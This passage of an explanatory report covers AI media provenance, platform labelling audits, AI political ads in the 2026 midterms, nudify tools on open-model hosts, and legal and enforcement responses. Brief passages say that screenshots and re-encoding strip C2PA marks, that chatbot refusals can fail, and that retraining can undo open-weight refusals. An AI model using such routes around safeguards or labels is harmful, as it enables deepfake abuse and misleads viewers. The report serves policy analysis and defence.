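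NewsGuard chose the claims, so the 80% isn't an estimate of how often Sora produces requested videos of false news in general. If the claims had been a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The result is consistent with the high score that Sora's output checks got on political persuasion in OpenAI's own test, because a fake news clip doesn't have to urge anyone to support a party. NewsGuard measured only whether Sora would make the videos, not whether many people would have seen or believed them.

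### How a file shows that AI made it

When a generator makes a realistic picture, provenance signals can still help viewers recognise it as AI-made. OpenAI and Google use metadata that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator adds a record to the file that identifies the picture as AI-made and lists the tool used, along with a cryptographic signature that ties the record to that picture. Software that recognises the signer can check whether anyone has changed the record or the picture since.

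The record can hold a lot of detail, but it is stored alongside the picture data, so any program that copies only the visible picture leaves it behind. A screenshot therefore lacks the record, and many platforms drop it when they re-encode an upload, or compress it again in their own format. The Decoder found no credentials in a copy of a Sora video saved from a web browser in the ordinary way.

Google's SynthID watermark is part of the image itself. The generator changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in 2026 because the watermark can survive screenshots that remove metadata. However, it carries less information than a C2PA record, and nobody can read it without the detector. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a company that issues digital certificates, told TechNewsWorld that simple crops, resizing and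 re-encoding can weaken such watermarks.

Viewers can see a visible watermark without any software. Sora put its name on its videos, and Google's video generator, Veo, adds a visible watermark, as The Star (2025) reported. Cropping can remove the mark, and a viewer who has never heard of Sora may not know that the name means the video is AI-generated.

| Signal | Where it is | How ordinary handling can lose it | What reading it takes |
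|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | In the file, alongside the picture | Screenshots, some ways of saving, re-encoding on upload | Software that understands the record and checks the signature |
| SynthID | In the pixels | Cropping, resizing or re-encoding can weaken it | A matching detector |
| Visible mark | On the picture | Cropping | A viewer who knows what it means |

None of these signals can show that a picture is real. A file without a mark may be a photograph, an AI picture that has lost its mark, or one made with an AI tool that never added a mark.

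OpenAI has previewed a public website where people can check an image for its own SynthID watermark and for C2PA metadata. General chatbots are a poor substitute. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake Sora videos, and The Decoder found that it reported no C2PA data in a clip that contained some. Gemini did better with Google's own pictures, identifying all five Nano Banana Pro images from which NewsGuard had removed the visible watermarks, perhaps because the invisible mark was still there.

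### Do platforms read the marks?

To label a post, a platform has to read the metadata before its own processing discards it. It also has to support the version of the standard that the generator used, and it needs a detector to find watermarks. It then has to keep the result with the post and show it to viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

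Journalists have tested how often all of this works by posting AI content that they made themselves.

| Test | What they posted | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | An AI video on eight platforms | One added a warning; all eight removed the metadata |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | Correctly labelled 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | Labelled from 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |

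YouTube was the only platform that warned viewers in the Washington Post's test, and it put the warning in the video's description, where few people would look, according to the article as reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A test with one video can't give a reliable labelling rate, but the loss of metadata on all eight platforms is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss also meant that a viewer who downloaded the clip could not check its origin.

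In its first, far larger test, Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

In the repeat test, published in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled about half of the AI content and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator compared the process to a slot machine, and the results depended partly on the device used for the upload.

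Some of the failures followed a pattern. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, explained that LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, which used a simpler metadata tag instead of C2PA. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but missed Google's, because Google used a more complex form of the C2PA record. Both platforms scored 67%, as expected if Indicator posted about equal amounts from the three companies and each platform missed one company entirely. Engineers could fix such gaps fairly easily. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, so a platform that reads only one can still apply a label.

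Partial labelling could mislead people who treat an unlabelled picture as real. If one image in five in a feed were AI-made, about 18% of the unlabelled images would be AI-made at Instagram's labelling rate, hardly better than the 20% with no labels at all. At LinkedIn's rate, the figure would be about 8%. Both estimates are optimistic, because Indicator used only tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output.

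Indicator's next audit, in August 2026, tested detectors rather than platforms. Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. Nobody appears to have repeated the platform test during the midterm campaign, so the March figures are the latest available.

### The midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its running total for 2026 was soon thousands of times higher.

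| Date of count | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | – |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to a final total from the journalism institute Poynter, reported after the election (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). In the October count, Republican campaigns and groups had paid for 81% of the ads and accounted for 88% of the spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

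The researchers' totals include any ad made even partly with AI, not just deepfakes. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and leaving a disclaimer off such an ad deceives hardly anyone. By contrast, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. Talarico called it lying. No published breakdown shows how many of the 220 ads put false words or actions on a real person.

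The share without disclaimers is probably an underestimate. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found ads through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for AI visuals, and an ad with a disclaimer is much easier to find in these ways than a well-made one without. In September, ads without a disclaimer were 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so about 60% more was spent on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one.

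Undisclosed AI political ads have continued despite state disclaimer laws, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer on political ads that use AI, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, but no federal rule does. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclaimers to this patchwork of laws. An undisclosed ad may therefore have been legal where it ran.

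### Why refusals and labels did not bind the campaigns

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone, not only official campaigns, from using the company's products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, including images and video. It also forbids deceptive synthetic media. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to plan events, summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver.

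The rule is hard to enforce one request at a time. An advertising agency may need only a few short clips for an ad that millions of people will see, and nothing in a clip of two people shaking hands would identify it to a classifier as campaign material. It is also unclear whether a single television ad counts as "scaled", since OpenAI's guidance mostly describes mass production and automated distribution. And a campaign that OpenAI turns away can use another company's generator if its terms allow political ads.

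Labels fail for other reasons. Exporting a finished ad may strip the metadata from its AI clips, and television viewers can't read the metadata anyway. The Communications Act bars US broadcast stations from censoring candidates' own ads, but stations have more freedom to reject ads from outside groups. That freedom could matter a great deal, because outside groups accounted for 77% of spending in the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

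Online platforms have more power over paid ads than over ordinary posts because they can review an ad before it runs. Meta began automatically labelling AI-made ads on Facebook and Instagram in June 2026, and advertisers can't opt out, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. In July, Google added a panel explaining how an ad was made. If these systems work as described, some viewers learned about the AI from the platform even when the campaign didn't mention it. Instagram's record with ordinary posts in March is a reason to doubt that the systems work that well. The Wesleyan figures don't show whether viewers learned about the AI this way, because they count disclaimers by advertisers.

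### Did the ads change any votes?

Nobody has shown that they did. The spending figures are estimates by AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm. They measure how hard a campaign tried to reach people, but not how many voters saw an ad, how many believed it, or whether anyone voted differently because of it.

Spending on AI ads was also modest for the campaign. Advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races alone between 28 September and 11 October, more than three times the $137 million spent on AI ads in the whole campaign up to then.

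Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, thinks the ads could do harm even when voters recognise them as AI. Some people may absorb the false claim anyway, he told Fortune, and others may stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts. Candidates may also have to spend their time on rebuttals. These predictions are reasonable, but the project's data do not measure any of these effects.

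Opinion polls don't measure deepfakes' effect on voters, because voters can disapprove of a tactic that still works on them. In a survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

In 2024, OpenAI saw no sign that election-related influence operations using its models had gone viral or built a lasting audience in the United States. That finding covers covert operations that OpenAI could detect on its own service, so it has little bearing on a television ad that a campaign pays to show voters.

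To measure the effect directly, researchers could randomly assign voters to see an AI attack ad, the same ad with a clear label, or an ordinary ad making the same accusation. Some days later, they could ask the voters what they believed about the candidate and how they planned to vote. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the label helps, and comparing the first and third would show whether fabricated footage persuades people more than the ordinary ad does.

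## What can stop tools built without refusals?

Nobody has shown that outside pressure can stop these tools permanently. Hosts, payment firms, search engines and courts can make them harder to find and use, which probably deters some casual users. But the most detailed study of such pressure found more deepfake activity than expected on other sites after a leading one closed.

### What is left when the provider won't help

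A nudify site has little reason to train its model to refuse, run classifiers or ban paying customers, because its business is undressing people in images. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 popular nudify websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). Most of the sites explicitly offered to undress women rather than people in general, and some could also depict the person in sexual positions. Payment methods included credit cards and cryptocurrency.

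Such a site still depends on companies that have no stake in the abuse. One firm hosts it, another registers its web address, and others bring in customers or process payments. Any of them can stop serving it without the operator's agreement.

An open-weight model depends on far fewer companies. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and further training may undo the model's refusals. Outsiders can remove the model from public view before a user downloads it, or act after the user posts a picture.

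| Who can act | What they can do | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | Remove a model, or check requests to models it runs | Use saved copies or another host |
| App store | Remove the app | Use a website |
| Advertising company | Reject the ads | Find the tool through search or a forum |
| Payment firm | Refuse to process payments | Pay in cryptocurrency or use a free tool |
| Search engine | Drop the site from results | Follow a link from elsewhere |
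| Web host or domain registrar | Take the site or its address offline | Follow the site to a new address |
| Prosecutors and courts | Fine, ban or prosecute operators, and seize domains | Use a tool run from another country |

### Image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main public library for open-weight models, with more than 2.9 million in July 2026. It also hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", demonstrations that let people try a model in a web browser without a powerful computer or technical skill.

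In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked of these Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none had code to check the prompt or the uploaded picture. The audit could have missed filters outside a Space's own code, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

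Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves would not make nude pictures. The researchers therefore took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June 2026 and asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with a plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) states that mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, although Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT show that this protection can fail. Nine models are too few to represent everything on Hugging Face, but they were the ones visitors were most likely to encounter.

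To find out what people wanted from such tools, AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, and a classifier labelled 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650, or 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. About 50 of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

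Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. Most of the others, if real, were private individuals, who are the least likely to have lawyers or a public following to help them. The researchers could not tell how many of the people were real rather than AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound, because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual uses. But it may not be one, because every request failed, and someone who kept rewording the same request would have been counted several times. The researchers deliberately stored nothing that could identify repeat users, so the 650 requests might have come from 600 people or from 60. Even so, an ordinary-looking image editor received hundreds of requests to sexualise someone within a week.

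Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. AI Forensics sent the company its findings before publication and included some of its feedback in the report. Two days after publication, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress released a letter asking Hugging Face how it had reviewed and approved such tools before they became public.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloads. When a Space runs on Hugging Face's computers, the request, the photograph and the result all pass through them, much as ChatGPT's traffic passes through OpenAI's. Hugging Face could therefore run a prompt classifier and an output classifier on every image-editing Space, without relying on each author to add them. Free classifiers catch much less than OpenAI's checks, but nearly all the audited Spaces had no check at all. Hugging Face would also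 have to decide how to treat lawful erotic images, which AI Forensics did not ask it to ban.

### Models made to copy one person

Many downloadable deepfake tools are small add-ons that teach an image model to draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image generators and add-ons. It found nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

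That is an average of about 430 downloads per model. The downloads show that people making deepfakes at home often relied on a public host to supply the model. They don't measure how many abusive images people made, because one downloaded model can produce thousands of pictures or none, and a model of an actor can also make an ordinary portrait.

Payment firms changed what Civitai offered. The site adjusted its content rules in April 2025, paused credit-card payments in May and turned to cryptocurrency. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai also banned models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

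Those 5,000 models are about a seventh as many as Hawkins and colleagues counted. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different collections, but it suggests that most of the banned models did not reappear on Hugging Face. Users may have moved copies elsewhere, and they probably saved the most popular models first. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes after the ban.

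A host may have the right rule but not enforce it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of Hugging Face's policy. The reporters did not have trouble finding them. A payment firm can threaten a host's income, so its demands are harder to ignore than a complaint from one of the women depicted.

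### Cutting off new customers

New users often find nudify tools through app stores, advertisements or search engines. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it removed 28 apps, and Google suspended several. The removals made those apps harder to obtain, but the numbers don't show how many customers switched to another app or a website.

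CrushAI, a nudify service, had placed thousands of ads on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind it in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. A lawsuit makes it riskier to evade an ad ban, which an advertiser can otherwise do by opening a new account. Meta has not published figures on how much CrushAI's traffic fell.

Months later, YouTube and X were still sending people to these tools. They directed more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue research summarised in OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Some of these visitors presumably left without making a picture, but the two companies could still cut off a large source of new customers without acting against the nudify sites themselves.

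Search engines could do the same. Researchers who searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for such tools found at least one route to them in each engine's first 20 results, 404 Media reported. A coalition of US state attorneys general had already asked search companies to act on such searches and payment platforms to remove sellers connected with deepfake pornography, according to Mass Insider (2025).

Removing a website doesn't always remove it from search results. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, search records still pointed to domains that had been removed, in some cases through seizure. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain once the authorities seize it.

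The study's headline finding, that deepfake pornography affects one in six women in the Parliament, includes women "associated with" the material as well as those depicted in it. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on what the study calls gateway sites, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait. These sites can bring customers to a tool without hosting any deepfakes, so a rule that only removes finished images would not cover them.

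### Suing operators and seizing domains

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of some of the world's most visited nudify websites, which together drew 200 million visitors in the first half of 2024, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. By June 2025, ten sites had closed. The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) announced that one defendant, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent ban on running such websites and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties.

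The ban on Briver and its owners may matter more than the fine, because it covers any new site they might open. But the city's case against other defendants continued and had expanded to include new websites and owners. The published results include the number of sites closed, but not how many of the 200 million visitors found another site.

In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 domains under a court order. The sites sold finished deepfake videos rather than a tool for undressing photographs. The videos depicted about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026). Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that one woman's complaint led to all 12 seizures.

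A domain seizure takes over a website's address, so that visitors see an official notice. The operator may still have the files and can put them up at another address. District Attorney Alvin Bragg's office promised to watch for that. It had charged nobody when it announced the seizures, and the state law it relied on makes the offence a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in jail. Bragg acknowledged that many other sites were still operating and said the people hosting the content were a good place to start.

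Operators and their servers are often in different countries, which slows enforcement. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), Italian police alerted US authorities to a site that federal officials seized in June 2026 under the Take It Down Act, and US investigators shared evidence with France. The US homeland security secretary called the seizure "the first of many wins" in a Department of Justice statement. Neither the federal nor the Manhattan announcement included data on what users did next.

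### After MrDeepfakes closed

The best evidence about what users do next comes from 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the two events as one shock because they happened too close together to separate.

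They followed three other sites from November 2024 through September 2025: the message board 4chan, a large forum and an image board. They withheld the names of the last two to avoid sending them visitors. For each site, they counted weekly posts in the sections most concerned with deepfakes. On the two unnamed sites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting.

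A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effect of the shock with a site's ordinary growth. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section, a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the average matched the deepfake section's activity before the shock, then used it to estimate what would have happened without the shock:

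gap = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights add up to 1, and none can be negative. Suppose 60% of one section's weekly posts plus 40% of another's closely matched the deepfake section's weekly posts until April. If those two sections later had 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the deepfake section would be expected to have 800. If it actually had 1,500, the gap would be 700.

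To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the target of the shock. They then ranked the sections by how much the prediction worsened after April. If the deepfake section ranked first of 27, the p-value was 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
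| Forum, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Image board, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Image board, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Image board, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Image board, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

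No section shows a statistically clear fall in posting, which is strong evidence that the shock did not cause a general collapse on these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between platforms instead of suppressing it. In an earlier example, MrDeepfakes itself opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

The evidence that the shock caused the increases is weaker. Forum activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to a British online-safety deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis back to that date, the average gap was 763 posts a week, close to the original estimate.

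Better AI tools could also explain an early rise. A new generator would increase deepfake posts but have little effect on sections for ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control would not capture the increase. The estimated effect of the law and the closure would then include the extra posts.

The image board's results are weaker evidence about real victims than they might appear in the table. Its "AI-generated" section can include invented people, and neither "Fakes" nor "Celebrities", the two sections more clearly about real people, changed significantly. Users may also have changed the labels they chose. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the analysis of that site begins during its recovery. The test also ranked only ten boards, so the lowest p-value it could give was 0.100.

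The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to be about private people, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

### Did users move, or did the number grow?

The study counted activity on each site but did not follow individuals between sites, so it cannot show that MrDeepfakes' users moved to the other three. Some of the growth probably came from elsewhere. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560 on the forum alone, while an earlier count found only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes in total. The larger figure may count some people more than once, and it may include former MrDeepfakes viewers who started posting.

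The study also does not measure the total amount of abuse. It has no figures for the posts that MrDeepfakes lost, people who only view deepfakes, or people who make them but never post. Activity on the remaining sites can rise sharply even when most people stop. Suppose a site with 1,000 users closes, 900 of them stop, and 100 join a forum that had 50 active members. The forum's active membership triples, but the total number of people involved falls from 1,050 to 150.

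Nobody knows whether anything like that happened in 2025, but there is reason to think convenience matters. Nudify sites were already drawing enormous traffic in 2024. Grok later brought something similar into X, where people didn't have to find a special site, and its image output rose sharply within days. Publicity explains part of that, but many of those users had probably never looked for a nudify tool. If convenience drew them in, making abuse harder should deter some of them.

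Forum contributors are a poor group for studying whether obstacles deter people, because they have already found a specialised site and often registered an account. Someone acting on a whim is more likely to give up when an app disappears or a card payment fails. A person determined to humiliate a former partner will probably keep searching, so these obstacles give the least protection to people targeted by the most persistent abusers.

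The study's data also ended almost eight months before platforms' removal duties under the Take It Down Act began, too early to judge the law in full. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on any of the three sites. The forum had no formal way to request a removal, and its records pointed to infrastructure in Belize. The law will do little to deter people on the forum if they don't expect anyone to enforce it.

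### Europe's ban on the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers supplying a tool as well as using it, so regulators can act before anyone posts a picture. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for companies that break the ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

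The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out two ways in which a supplier can break the ban. One is to offer a system intended to make the prohibited images. The other covers general image generators, and it applies when both of these are true:

- The prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification.
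- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, and abuse detection as possible safeguards. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The law sets no maximum failure rate, so a supplier can comply even if a few prohibited images get through, but it would have trouble defending a system that allows requests its competitors routinely block. The supplier must also address foreseeable attempts to bypass its safeguards, so blocking only the exact request in a complaint may not be enough.

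A commercial nudify site plainly falls under the ban. An image editor that undresses people on a plain request, with no checks, also appears to. Seven of the nine models in AI Forensics' test did this. But the person who published a Space may be an anonymous hobbyist, and it is less clear when the company hosting it would be responsible.

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies on other people's computers. The preamble allows for this by saying that the corrections a supplier must make should be reasonable for the way it released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. The developer's responsibility for modified copies may also depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If attaching a ready-made add-on counts, the developer may escape responsibility for what the combination produces. If it doesn't, the developer may have to prevent uses of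 its model that it can no longer observe. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The part of the ban that protects adults covers only realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of the bikini pictures Grok made in January would probably have been lawful under it. The EU chose this limit partly to protect free expression and lawful products such as virtual clothes fitting. A tool designed to make intimate images of real people can also remain legal if it reliably obtains each person's explicit consent.

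The ban on use also has a gap, because it applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph would instead be subject to national criminal law. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its rules to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve.

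### Britain, Minnesota and free speech

The British government also announced plans in December 2025 to make it a crime to create or supply nudify tools, and in the summer of 2026 it still aimed to have a ban by the end of the year. It had earlier proposed a separate offence for AI tools designed to produce CSAM. Making supply a crime would let prosecutors charge an operator who may serve thousands of users, whereas under the law on creating sexual deepfakes the police have to find each user individually.

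Minnesota has passed a law aimed at nudify tools, and it faces a challenge on free-speech grounds. Such laws are harder to defend in the United States than in Europe because of the First Amendment. A ban on a tool takes effect before anyone has made or published a harmful image, and a broadly written ban could also affect artists, consenting adult performers, and general image editors that some users misuse.

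Supporters of such bans can answer that a service built to undress the person in any photograph a customer uploads has few lawful uses, and that an exception for consent would protect most of those uses. That argument is weaker for an open-weight editor with millions of ordinary uses, although some of those editors will make the same picture. A legislature that writes a narrow law so that it survives in court may therefore leave out general-purpose tools.
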